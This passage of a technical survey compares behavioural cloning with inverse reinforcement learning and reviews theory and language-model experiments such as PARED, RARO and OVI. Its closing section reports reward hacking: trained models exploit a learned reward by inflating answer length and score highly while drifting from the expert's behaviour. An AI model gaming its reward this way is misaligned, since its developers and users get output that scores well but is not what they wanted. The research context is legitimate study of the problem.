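Despite this equivalence, the two approaches can differ in practice. A designer who models the reward can assume that it is a weighted sum of a few features, that most of the weights are zero, or that the resulting controller is stable. These assumptions may be hard to express as constraints on a policy. They change which policies the learner can choose, so it may do better or worse than behavioural cloning.

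To use them, the designer also needs the dynamics. If the reward is myopic, V is zero and the recordings are enough. Otherwise, the learner needs rollouts or a model of the road to compute V.

Knowing the dynamics can matter a great deal with continuous actions. Simchowitz and his co-authors proved that error grows exponentially for simple cloned policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that inverse reinforcement learning avoids this growth if it uses the true dynamics, the true reward belongs to the reward class, and the recordings are enough to estimate the expert's average reward for every candidate in the class.

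### How fast the error shrinks

Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and grew with the square of the horizon. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Cutting the bound to a tenth then takes 10 times as many demonstrations instead of 100.

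They measure this error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the expert's drives and the learner's:

Σ_τ P(τ) · ln(P(τ) / Q(τ)),

where P and Q are the probabilities of a drive τ under the expert and the learner. It is zero when the two behave identically. If the reward class can't reproduce the expert, the divergence of the best available policy remains however much data there is, and the 1/n rate describes the rest.

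The faster rate comes from the shape of the loss. The recordings affect the loss only through the expert's average features, and the sampling error in those averages is of order 1/√n. This error tilts the loss slightly, which moves its minimum by a distance of the same order. The loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so a shift of that size raises it by an amount of order 1/n. Most of the proof shows that the curvature doesn't change too abruptly over that distance.

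With d features, deterministic transitions and an expert that the class can represent, the average divergence should be about d/(2n) when the number of demonstrations n is large, according to classical statistics. For 20 features and 1,000 demonstrations, that is 0.01. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that in this setting no method can estimate the feature weights faster than at rate 1/n.

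The convex method can need more demonstrations when transitions are random, because the randomness adds noise to the average features. Maximum likelihood over the same reward class would probably not need these extra demonstrations, but its loss isn't convex. It remains an open question whether any algorithm can be both efficient with data and practical to compute.

The imitation gap doesn't necessarily shrink at the 1/n rate. With the coin-tossing expert, a learner that picks one branch 51% of the time has a divergence of 0.0002, but its expected cost differs from the expert's by 1% of the difference in cost between the branches. When the true reward belongs to the class, the bound on the gap is of order 1/√n, plus a term for the randomness that the entropy bonus encourages. The designer can shrink that term by reducing β as the amount of data grows.

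The faster rate also doesn't give inverse reinforcement learning an advantage over cloning, because the log-loss analysis by Foster and colleagues gives cloning the same d/n rate for a class of policies built from d features in a similar way. Which method needs less data then depends on whether the small reward class or the small policy class contains the expert.

### An adversarial method without rollouts

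Some adversarial methods can also train on recordings alone, which removes much of what distinguishes them from cloning. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) introduced ValueDICE, which matches the expert's distribution of states and actions without a separate reward model. It did better than cloning on several simulated robots when given a single demonstration and no rollouts.

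Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, argue that without rollouts the method can't benefit from matching distributions. Its objective then covers only states in the recordings, so it gives the learner no guidance anywhere else. They prove two special cases, both for finite lists of states and actions:

- If the discount factor is zero, the cloned policy is one of the best solutions to ValueDICE's objective.
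- If the learner instead minimises the sum of absolute differences between the two distributions, has one demonstration and acts uniformly at random in unrecorded states, the cloned policy is the best solution.

Li and colleagues expect the same to hold for other adversarial methods, but they haven't proved it, even for ValueDICE with its usual discount factor.

Their experiments suggest why ValueDICE had looked better. The cloned policy did well early in training and then got worse, a sign of overfitting to the one demonstration. With *weight decay*, a penalty on large network weights, cloning performed as well as ValueDICE. ValueDICE already had its own weight penalty and performed poorly without it. The original cloning baseline also learned how much randomness to add to its actions, which Li and colleagues found harmful.

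The choice of optimiser mattered even with rollouts. When Li and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of ten demonstrations, ValueDICE failed, but DAC, an earlier adversarial method that matches the same distributions, still worked. They attribute the failure to ValueDICE's lack of a *target network*, a separate copy of the value network that DAC uses to stabilise training.

Cloning and reward fitting can minimise the same loss on the same recordings, so learning a reward does not by itself explain a better result. Unless the difference is due to luck in a small sample, one learner must have used a different class of policies, more access to the environment, or a better optimisation procedure, including its penalties. In the ValueDICE comparison with one demonstration, adding a penalty to cloning removed most of the difference.

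## Whether the reward or the policy is easier to model

Cloning and reward fitting can produce the same policy, so the choice between them depends partly on whether the expert's behaviour or the expert's goal is easier to describe. A teacher's rule for marking a sum as correct is short, but a full description of how that teacher writes out solutions would be very long.

### Questions with many correct answers

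*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with a single step. The learner sees a question, gives an answer and never finds out how the answer scored. It trains on questions that are each paired with one expert answer. A maths question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or spacing, and the learner has to give only one. Joshi and colleagues argue that developers face exactly this problem when they fine-tune a language model on worked examples.

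The log-loss guarantee for cloning assumes that a small policy class contains the expert's policy. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that a small reward class, ℛ, contains the true reward, and they let the expert choose among the correct answers in any way. The class might consist of every parameter setting of a network that scores question-answer pairs. If the network has N 32-bit parameters, log₂|ℛ| is at most 32N, however many correct answers there are.

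If the expert is optimal, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. Any policy class can be turned into a reward class by defining, for each policy, a reward function that is 1 for the answers the policy might produce and 0 for all others. This creates no more reward functions than there were policies, and a learner that does well on the reward made from the expert's policy also does well on the true one. In the other direction, a small reward class can correspond to a very large policy class. With 10 correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, one reward function is enough to specify which answers are correct, but an expert who always answers a given question in the same way could have any of 10^1000 policies.

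### How maximum likelihood goes wrong

Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, of which the true reward accepts 11 and a rival candidate reward accepts 10. They have only one answer in common, which the expert always gives. To use maximum likelihood, the learner needs a policy for each reward, and a natural choice is to pick uniformly among the answers that reward accepts. The rival's policy then gives the expert's answer a probability of 1/10, compared with 1/11 for the true reward's policy. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival, however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting policy is right only 10% of the time. Joshi and colleagues prove that with more possible answers, the accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero.

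Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes the same mistake in this example. Both candidate reward functions give the expert's answer the same reward, but the true one rewards more alternative answers, so a soft-optimal policy for it would pick the expert's answer less often.

The learner could instead consider every policy that gives only answers accepted by some candidate reward. This class does contain the expert's policy, but it is so large that the data may not narrow it down. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. One candidate reward accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. If the first is correct, every demonstration is a 0, which is consistent with both rewards. Answering 1 on a question that isn't in the data has no effect on the likelihood, so maximum likelihood does not rule it out. The learner could still pick a correct policy by luck, because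 some of the tied policies are correct, whereas in the example with 20 answers the only maximum-likelihood policy is wrong.

### A weighted vote

The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose never commits to one reward. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the learner goes through the demonstrations one at a time:

1. Read the question and give the answer with the most support, which is the total weight of the candidates that accept it.
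2. Look at the expert's answer and set the weight of every candidate that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every candidate that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's.

In the example with 20 answers, both candidates accept the expert's answer, so the learner gives it straight away.

The doubling may seem odd, since the learner doesn't know whether its own answer was wrong. It works because the total weight can never rise. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the expert's, so the weight that step 2 removes is at least as large as the weight that step 3 adds. With an optimal expert, the true reward never loses weight, and its weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After M mistakes it is at least 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total of |ℛ|. Therefore

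M ≤ log₂|ℛ|.

With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions it gets. Without the doubling, a learner that follows the majority vote of the surviving candidates could make nearly half a million mistakes.

To answer new questions, the learner goes through its n demonstrations once, saves the weights at every stage, and uses a randomly chosen stage for each new question. If the expert is optimal, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

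(16 · log|ℛ| + 12 · log(2/δ)) / n.

The error is thus of order log|ℛ|/n and doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. If the expert falls short of the best possible average reward by Δ, the bound gains a term of order √(Δ · log|ℛ|/n). The game-theoretic method of Syed and Schapire also shifts weight between candidate rewards. Joshi and colleagues believe it would work here too, but with an error that shrinks only as 1/√n even when the expert is optimal.

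The weighted vote doesn't need to identify the true reward or reproduce how often the expert gives each answer. If every answer to every question is correct, a learner can match the expert's reward without any data. But if there are infinitely many possible questions, no fixed number of demonstrations guarantees that the learner can match these frequencies.

The method is hard to compute because it keeps a separate weight for every candidate, and a network with N 32-bit parameters has up to 2^(32N) settings. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a practical approximation could compete with cloning for fine-tuning language models.

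### Knowing the goal but not the way

In tasks with more than one step, a small reward class is no longer enough. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the learner knows the reward exactly but may still need on the order of X/ε rounds of interaction to get within ε of the expert, where X is the number of states. This holds even if the learner can query the expert in each round. The reward identifies which states are good, but not which actions lead to them. A driver may know which hotel to reach but not which way to turn at any of 1,000 junctions. If the right turn at one junction gives no clue about the next, the driver has to ask or experiment at most of them. The result does not apply to text generation, because the learner already knows what each action does.

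The missing information is in the expert's *value function*, the reward version of AggreVaTe's cost-to-go. This function can still be simpler than the expert's policy. Two equally good lanes have equal values, whatever makes the expert prefer one. Viano and colleagues describe a family of tasks in which the expert responds to irrelevant details in a complicated observation. Any policy class that contains all these experts must be exponentially large, but a two-dimensional class of value functions is enough.

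### How OVI uses value functions

Given candidate value functions that include the expert's, OVI learns a separate policy for each time step, starting with the first:

1. Roll out the policies learned for earlier steps, and ask the expert what to do in each state they lead to.
2. Start with a policy that gives every action the same probability.
3. Find the candidate value function that puts the expert's actions furthest ahead of the learner's in these states.
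4. Multiply the probability of each action by e^(ηQ), where Q is its value under that candidate and η is a step size, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, average the resulting policies, and move on to the next time step.

Suppose the expert goes left at a fork. If one candidate gives left a value of 1 and right a value of 0, step 3 selects it and step 4 moves the learner towards left. If every candidate gives both branches the same value, the learner can keep choosing at random without losing anything.

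As in the Forward algorithm, working on one time step at a time keeps the states fixed while the policy changes.

The number of expert queries in the guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and doesn't depend on the size of any policy class. But to bring the gap below ε, the theorem requires on the order of T⁵R⁴/ε⁴ queries, ignoring logarithms, where R is the largest possible total reward. Halving ε multiplies the number by 16. A variant, OVI+, needs only about T³R²/ε² queries, but the bound on its rollouts still grows with 1/ε⁴.

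### Why recordings are not enough

Value functions can mislead a learner that has only recordings. Suppose a car can go left or right at a first junction, and both routes earn a total reward of 1 if the driver then makes the correct turn at a second junction. The expert always goes left at the first junction. Because the two routes have equal values, a policy computed from the values goes right half the time. The recordings don't include the second junction on that side, and the learner has two candidate value functions that disagree about the correct turn there. Whatever rule the learner uses, it will choose the wrong turn there at least half the time under one of the candidates. Its expected loss is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, even with unlimited recordings.

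Viano and colleagues prove a bound of 1/4 for a two-step task with three states. The bound applies to offline methods that turn candidate values into action probabilities, including several existing algorithms. Behavioural cloning would handle the two junctions correctly because it would copy the expert's first turn to the left.

Viano and colleagues use two-step tasks with many states to show a limit of all offline methods. Any learner that has only recordings of the expert needs on the order of X/ε of them, even though there are just two candidate value functions. OVI can solve these tasks by asking the expert about a single state that the expert wouldn't normally visit.

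Recordings may be enough if the expert visits a sufficiently wide range of states. Viano and colleagues prove this for SPOIL, an offline method that also uses value functions, when the expert is optimal, but they don't think the condition is easy to meet in practice.

### Learners with smaller networks

Viano and colleagues tested these ideas in four standard simulated control tasks. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners also had two hidden layers, but with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units in each. Cloning and SPOIL received 10 expert trajectories, while DAgger and OVI received expert labels on their own trajectories over 10 rounds. They ran each experiment with 50 random seeds.

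With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks. Their performance fell as the networks shrank, but OVI performed well even with two units per layer and did best across the range of sizes. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI. These results fit the theory, because neither interaction nor value functions alone gave the same benefit. However, the experiments used a version of OVI with one policy for all time steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Network size is also only a rough measure of which policies and value functions a network can represent.

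In a separate artificial task, OVI closed the reward gap faster than DAgger. DAgger's trajectories became more similar to the expert's during training, while OVI's stayed as different as they were at the start. DAgger would therefore have scored better on a test that counts disagreements with the expert, although OVI earned more reward.

OVI might also make reward-based learning more practical for language models. It chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas the weighted vote has to search all possible sequences of words for the best-supported complete answer. But OVI also needs a network that can estimate the value of an unfinished answer, and an expert that can continue the learner's own text. Viano and colleagues leave testing this in real language models to future experiments.

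### When no available policy matches the expert

The small learner networks illustrate *misspecification*, where the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that log-loss cloning can then choose a policy much worse than the best one available, even with unlimited data.

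Suppose the expert is deterministic and the policy class for the 100-step road contains two policies. The *fair-weather* policy copies the expert except in fog, which affects one drive in 1,000. In fog, it gives the expert's action a probability of 1/2 at every step. The *hesitant* policy copies the expert except at one junction on every drive, where it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.95.

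| Policy | Average log loss per drive | Drives with any departure from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-weather | 0.001 × 100 × ln 2 = 0.069 | 0.1% |
| Hesitant | −ln 0.95 = 0.051 | 5% |

Cloning selects the hesitant policy, which departs from the expert on fifty times as many drives as the fair-weather policy. If the road were twice as long, the fair-weather policy's log loss would double, although it would still depart from the expert on only 0.1% of drives. Cloning would then select the hesitant policy even if it departed from the expert on 12% of drives.

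Rohatgi and colleagues measure this with an *approximation factor*, which compares the learner's squared Hellinger distance from the expert with that of the best policy in the class. For log-loss cloning, this factor can grow in proportion to T · ln W, where W is an upper bound on the ratio of an action's probability under the expert to its probability under any policy in the class. If some policy in the class gives zero probability to an action the expert takes, the factor can be infinite.

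A learner with unlimited computing power can keep the factor constant. The *ρ-estimator*, a statistical method that Rohatgi and colleagues adapt to imitation, compares two policies by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to a whole drive. It turns this ratio into a score between −1 and 1, so one foggy drive can't outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. In the example it would choose the fair-weather policy. But it has to compare each policy with whichever policy in the class scores best against it, which is impractical for large networks.

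More practical changes help less. Rohatgi and colleagues clone several policies on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator only to choose among them, which protects against an unlucky sample. If the expert is a model whose action probabilities the learner can see, mixing those probabilities into the learner's own during training removes the dependence on W. The factor still grows roughly in proportion to T.

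Any method that adds up separate losses for each step faces this barrier in the worst case. The barrier applies even to some interactive methods, such as the Forward algorithm. The proof uses an example in which the best available policy's squared distance from the expert is only 2^(−T), so it doesn't show that the problem is severe when the mismatch is larger.

### The cost of a better algorithm

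Rohatgi and colleagues also give evidence that no fast algorithm can avoid the problem entirely. They study models that choose each token from a weighted sum of fixed features, and relate the task to *learning parities with noise*. In that problem, each label records whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. Cryptographers assume that no fast algorithm can find the subset. If they are right, no polynomial-time learner can keep the approximation factor constant, or nearly constant, as T grows.

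A factor such as √T remains possible. For sequences over a two-symbol alphabet, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns blocks of K steps at a time and reduces the factor to about T/K. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed K, but the running time rises steeply with K.

The size of the problem depends on how one measures closeness to the expert. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) cites a newer result in which cloning has a constant approximation factor if the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert to the learner. In the fog example, the hesitant policy is closer by that measure, at 0.051 compared with 0.069. But someone who cares about the share of drives that go wrong would still prefer the fair-weather policy.

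Liu and colleagues study the divergence in the other direction, which penalises a student model for doing things its teacher would rarely do. They find that common DAgger-style training can fail on this measure. Suppose a good policy would handle the edge of a ditch badly but almost never goes there, while a bad policy goes there often. If the bad policy collects the training data, the good one looks worse on those states, so the learner keeps the bad one. Liu and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to states the policy being evaluated would rarely reach.

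They also prove that recordings of the teacher can be as informative as the student's own rollouts for this purpose, if the teacher reveals its action probabilities and the mismatch isn't too extreme. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds of Viano and colleagues, which apply to a learner that sees only the expert's actions and has a small class of value functions instead of a small policy class.

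### What rollouts can and cannot fix

On the three-lane road, rollouts let a car with a faulty policy make its fault harmless. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask whether inverse reinforcement learning can do this efficiently with any policy class.

If the learner knows the dynamics, demonstrations contain enough information. STILE uses a Scheffé tournament, which compares candidate policies in pairs. For each pair, it takes the outcomes that one candidate makes more likely than the other, then checks which candidate better predicts how often those outcomes occur in the data. With 1,000 candidates there are 499,500 pairs, so it isn't practical for large policy classes.

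Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no inverse reinforcement learning method can guarantee success with a number of interactions that grows polynomially with the horizon. A practical method therefore needs additional structure in the task or the policy class.

### Checking an answer and producing one

When developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, fitting a reward model and then optimising against it usually works better than training directly on the choices. Swamy and colleagues examine why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

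The result is puzzling because a reward model can't add information to the recorded choices, by a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. Under ideal conditions, the two approaches even have the same solution.

Swamy and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage methods on summarising text, using language models from the open Pythia family. The one-stage method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. In the two-stage method, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, a reward model ranked them, and DPO then trained the language model on the best and the worst. Both methods used the same starting model, human choices and training settings.

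GPT-4o, as judge, chose the two-stage model's summaries more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap stayed about the same when Swamy and colleagues trained on less of the data. A round of two-stage training with no new human choices also improved a model that had already completed one-stage training.

The experiments test five other explanations for the advantage:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as a full account |
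|---|---|
| The model's own samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the original choices, so they add no information |
| One-stage training fails to keep the model close to its starting point | Both methods used the same penalty for moving away, and the advantage remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of texts barely improved the results |
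| Reward models can use more varied data | Two-stage training still helped when all the data came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They were already more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves unexplained |

Swamy and colleagues don't rule out a contribution from any of these.

### The generation-verification gap

They favour the explanation that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. They call this a *generation-verification gap* and illustrate it with a maze. Someone judging a route needs to know only that it should reach the goal without passing through a wall, while someone following a policy needs the best direction at every point. A few examples may be enough to learn the rule for judging routes, and reinforcement learning can then compute the directions.

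On this account, the two-stage method searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, without creating any information, while one-stage training searches all policies. This can hold even when the reward and policy networks are the same size, because training tends to need fewer examples to find simple functions.

Swamy and colleagues argue that learning the value function of a soft-optimal policy is as hard as learning the policy itself, because in each state the actions' values and log-probabilities differ only by a constant. The value function in OVI avoids this difficulty when the expert isn't soft-optimal. It can give two actions equal values even if the expert always picks one of them, so it can be simpler than the policy.

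Swamy and colleagues first checked whether judging summaries was in fact simpler. A reward model much smaller than the language model was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. They then tried to remove the gap in two ways:

- *Making the answers simpler.* When the model had to write two-word summaries, two-stage training improved on one-stage training by about 1 percentage point at most.
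- *Making the reward more complicated.* They scored summaries by how many words matched a particular human summary in the same order. Checking then requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Two-stage training brought no improvement, although further one-stage training still helped slightly.

These results are good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted when the advantage would disappear. But both tests changed other things too. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind, and GPT-4o made the choices in that test instead of people. All the experiments were on summarisation, so they don't show how large the gap is in driving or robot control.

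### From preferences to demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues trained their reward models on comparisons, which include examples of worse answers, whereas a demonstration shows only what the expert did. In the example with 20 answers, unlimited demonstrations can't distinguish the true reward from its rival, because the expert's only answer is on both lists. A single reliable comparison could, if it showed that another answer on the true reward's list was better than one on the rival's.

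The argument about search also applies to demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues note that their objective isn't specific to preferences, and they cite studies in which learned rewards also helped language models that trained on demonstrations. If a simple reward explains the expert's behaviour, limiting the learner to policies that are optimal for simple rewards can reduce the number of demonstrations it needs.

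Learning the reward is harder, however. Inverse reinforcement learning has to contrast the expert's behaviour with the learner's own, some of which may be as good as the expert's. A classifier that separates the two may penalise a correct answer because the expert would have worded it differently. The weighted vote avoids this by considering only rewards from a small class, but the designer must know enough about the task to choose a class that contains the true reward.

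## Experiments comparing cloning with learned rewards

In published comparisons of cloning and learned rewards, the two learners rarely have the same resources. The learner with a reward usually also gets practice in the environment, more training steps, or a second model that scores its outputs. Poor tuning of the clone can widen the difference in performance further. Interpreting a result therefore requires knowing what resources each learner had and how carefully the researchers trained the clone.

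### Nine control tasks in 2016

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning on the true cost and recorded different numbers of demonstrations, each with about 50 state-action pairs. Every learner used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each.

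GAIL usually outperformed cloning. On most of the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores zero, regardless of how few demonstrations it had. Cloning did reasonably well on four of these tasks once it had enough data, but on the humanoid it never exceeded 60%, while GAIL matched the expert with every data set. The exception was Reacher, where a simulated arm moves to a target and cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

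Ho and Ermon also tested two methods that restrict rewards to weighted sums of fixed features. Both did worse than choosing actions at random on Ant, a four-legged robot.

GAIL trained at length in the simulator, whereas the cloned policy learned only from recorded pairs. It trained on just 70% of those, because Ho and Ermon held back the rest and stopped training when the error on them stopped falling. With four demonstrations, that left about 140 pairs for training.

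Cloning has done better in later control tests. It matched ValueDICE when trained with weight decay, matched the best learned-reward method in the maze used by Ren and colleagues, and did well on all four of Viano and colleagues' tasks when the network was large enough. None of these tests repeats the 2016 comparison exactly, so the choice of tasks may explain some of the improvement.

### Fine-tuning is cloning with tokens as actions

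Developers usually adapt a language model to demonstrations by *supervised fine-tuning*. They collect prompts x with expert answers y and minimise

−Σ_j ln π(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_(j−1)),

where y_j is the j-th token of the answer. This is log-loss cloning. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, note that fine-tuning also shares cloning's weaknesses, namely distribution shift and compounding errors.

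Language models do a great deal of behavioural cloning before fine-tuning, because pretraining minimises the same loss on ordinary text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations therefore adjusts a policy that can already write fluently.

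Jiang and colleagues show that one can also write fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π(y|x) if the model reproduces the demonstrated answer exactly, and zero otherwise. A model that gives that answer a probability of 0.001 earns 1,000 on one attempt in 1,000 and nothing on the rest. Some of the rest may be equally good answers in different words, which a learned reward can credit.

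### An early test with T5 and PaLM 2

Wulfmeier and colleagues ran one of the first large comparisons on language models, using T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small version of PaLM 2. The tasks were summarisation, school mathematics and translation. Their main method, an offline version of IQ-Learn, minimises the following loss for each token of the demonstrations:

−ln π(a|s) + λ · [ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · V(s′)]².

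The first term is the cloning loss. The bracketed expression is the reward implied by the model's probabilities and values, so the penalty keeps this reward small. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary cloning.

The clearest results are from translating English into German, with 285 million training examples. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured quality by BLEU, which scores a translation out of 100 by its similarity to a human one. Three settings with λ = 0 scored between 32.3 and 32.8 on the test set. All 17 settings with a penalty scored higher, between 33.7 and 35.7. On the other tasks the improvements were mostly small, though clearer in mathematics. The T5 models trained with IQ-Learn also gave more varied answers.

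The clone was a reasonably strong baseline. Wulfmeier and colleagues stopped its translation training early because it was overfitting, and also tried an entropy bonus, which reduced its accuracy. They didn't report a clone with weight decay, which had been the important change in the comparison with ValueDICE. The omission matters because one of IQ-Learn's advantages was its resistance to overfitting. On the smallest set of summaries, the clone got worse as training went on, while IQ-Learn did not.

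### PARED: a reward from eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested PARED, a method whose reward depends on only eight properties of an answer: its length, the shares of five topics, and helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter language model. A simple classifier uses these properties, their squares and their products to estimate the probability D that an answer came from the expert, and the reward is ln D. The model being trained then learns from its own answers by reinforcement learning, while the researchers keep refitting the classifier to its recent answers.

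In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and pairs with conflicting verdicts counted as ties. The table gives each trained model's share of wins against its starting model, excluding ties.

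| Learner and demonstrations | Fine-tuning only | Learned reward only | Fine-tuning, then learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 for adults and children | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen, 500 for adults and children | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 4,000 for adults and children | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen, 4,000 for a general audience | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

With 4,000 demonstrations from GPT-5.1, fine-tuning Qwen worked better than using the learned reward alone, and combining the two worked best. With 500, the learned reward alone worked better than fine-tuning alone, though the 95% intervals for their win rates overlap slightly (60.6–68.3% and 54.0–61.7%). Fine-tuning before using the reward added almost nothing in that case. Adding the reward after fine-tuning raised the win rate in every row of the table.

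Leaving out ties makes the percentages larger. In the first row, the model with both kinds of training won 599 of 800 comparisons (75%), lost 99 and tied 102. Fine-tuning alone won 65% and the reward alone 55%.

The experiment has other limits. The models are small, the expert and the judge are both AI systems, and the judge may favour a certain style or length. The intervals account for the limited number of prompts but not for variation between training runs.

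### Was the fine-tuning strong enough?

Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on the GPT-5.1 demonstrations for one pass and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The reinforcement learning ran for 1,250 steps regardless of the number of demonstrations. Given their batch sizes, this was 5 passes over the prompts with 4,000 demonstrations and 40 passes with 500. The clone may therefore have had too little training in the 500-demonstration test, the only GPT-5.1 test where Qwen did clearly better with the reward alone.

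They took more care over the general-audience test, where they tried several learning rates for fine-tuning. The learned reward still produced better results than cloning by a wide margin. However, they cut off the fine-tuning examples at 2,048 tokens, so the clone may not have been trained on the ends of some long answers.

Gemma gained nothing from fine-tuning. The judge may have considered Gemma's original answers as good as the demonstrations, or the training settings may have suited it badly, but the win rates don't show which explanation is right.

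### RARO: a critic that compares answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a language model to provide the reward. In their method, RARO, one language model serves as both learner and critic. The learner reasons through a question in writing and then answers it. The critic compares this answer with the expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns reward for picking correctly, and the learner earns reward when the critic picks the learner's answer. Both get partial credit for a tie.

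Experiments with RARO used Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the learner has to combine four numbers to make 24. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 40.7% of the puzzles after fine-tuning and 54.4% with RARO. Reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers reached 57.7%. On harder mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.2% before training, 42.3% after fine-tuning, 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with the checker. When a model of the same size wrote poems, GPT-5 preferred its poem to the expert's 5.9% of the time after fine-tuning and 25.0% with RARO.

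The fine-tuned models learned only from the expert's answers, which included no reasoning, so they mostly had no chance to work a problem out. This explains much of the difference in Countdown. RARO's learner solved 33.1% of the puzzles when it could write only 256 tokens and 61.3% when it could write 4,096. The clone solved 40.7% at every limit.

Cai and colleagues also had the starting model write an explanation for each expert answer and then fine-tuned on both. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score to 48.6%, but the Countdown score was only 12.5%, probably because the small starting model's explanations were poor. None of the baselines trained on reasoning written by the expert, which would have been a stronger form of cloning.

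### Combining and replacing the classifier

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations with an automatic checker. Its method, VARL, is for tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct but not whether it has the other qualities of expert work. According to Wiliński and colleagues, a classifier compares the learner's answers with the demonstrations, and its score affects the reward for answers that pass the check. The classifier is meant to preserve qualities the checker does not measure and make the checker harder to exploit.

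A learner can also compare its answers with demonstrations without training a classifier. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues do this in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), using features from a fixed language model. The learner generates its own continuations and receives reward for bringing their average features closer to those of the demonstrations. In coding and translation, this method was more accurate than fine-tuning and matched reinforcement learning with a checker.

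Jelassi and colleagues also report a lower held-out log loss for feature matching than for fine-tuning, although fine-tuning trains directly on that loss. In practice, the method also includes the log loss, so feature matching may have helped partly by reducing overfitting. A better-regularised clone might then have closed some of the gap.

### Rewards that favour long answers

Learners can exploit a learned reward, and in text they often do so by changing the length of their answers, as Wulfmeier and colleagues saw with GAIL. The model can raise its total reward by ending its answer at once if the reward for each token is negative, or by writing more if it is positive. In one summarisation test, it often wrote until it reached the maximum length. Adding the cloning loss helped to prevent this, but GAIL was still very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2, and the T5 models had to start from a cloned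 policy.

Wiliński and colleagues tested what happens when PARED's classifier is fitted once and then left unchanged. The fine-tuned Qwen model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier rated a randomly chosen demonstration as more expert-like than a randomly chosen model answer only about 8% of the time. The model was earning a high reward while its answers became less like the expert's.

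The classifier's weights on length were positive for both audiences, so longer answers could receive higher rewards. A likely reason is that the fine-tuned model's answers were already hard to tell from the demonstrations, so the classifier had little to learn except small, unreliable differences. Reinforcement learning then pushed one of these differences far beyond the range in the data.

Refitting the classifier mostly stopped the learner from exploiting length. Average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the win rate against the starting model was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% with the unchanged classifier. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, giving win rates of 83.7% with the unchanged classifier and 84.6% with the refitted one. Even with refitting, the learner might find other shortcuts.

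Including or omitting a single feature may also change whether the learned reward beats cloning. When Qwen trained on the refitted reward without fine-tuning, its win rate was 72.1% with length included as a feature and 84.6% without it, compared with 79.0% for fine-tuning. The comparison is only approximate because the researchers judged these models in separate batches.

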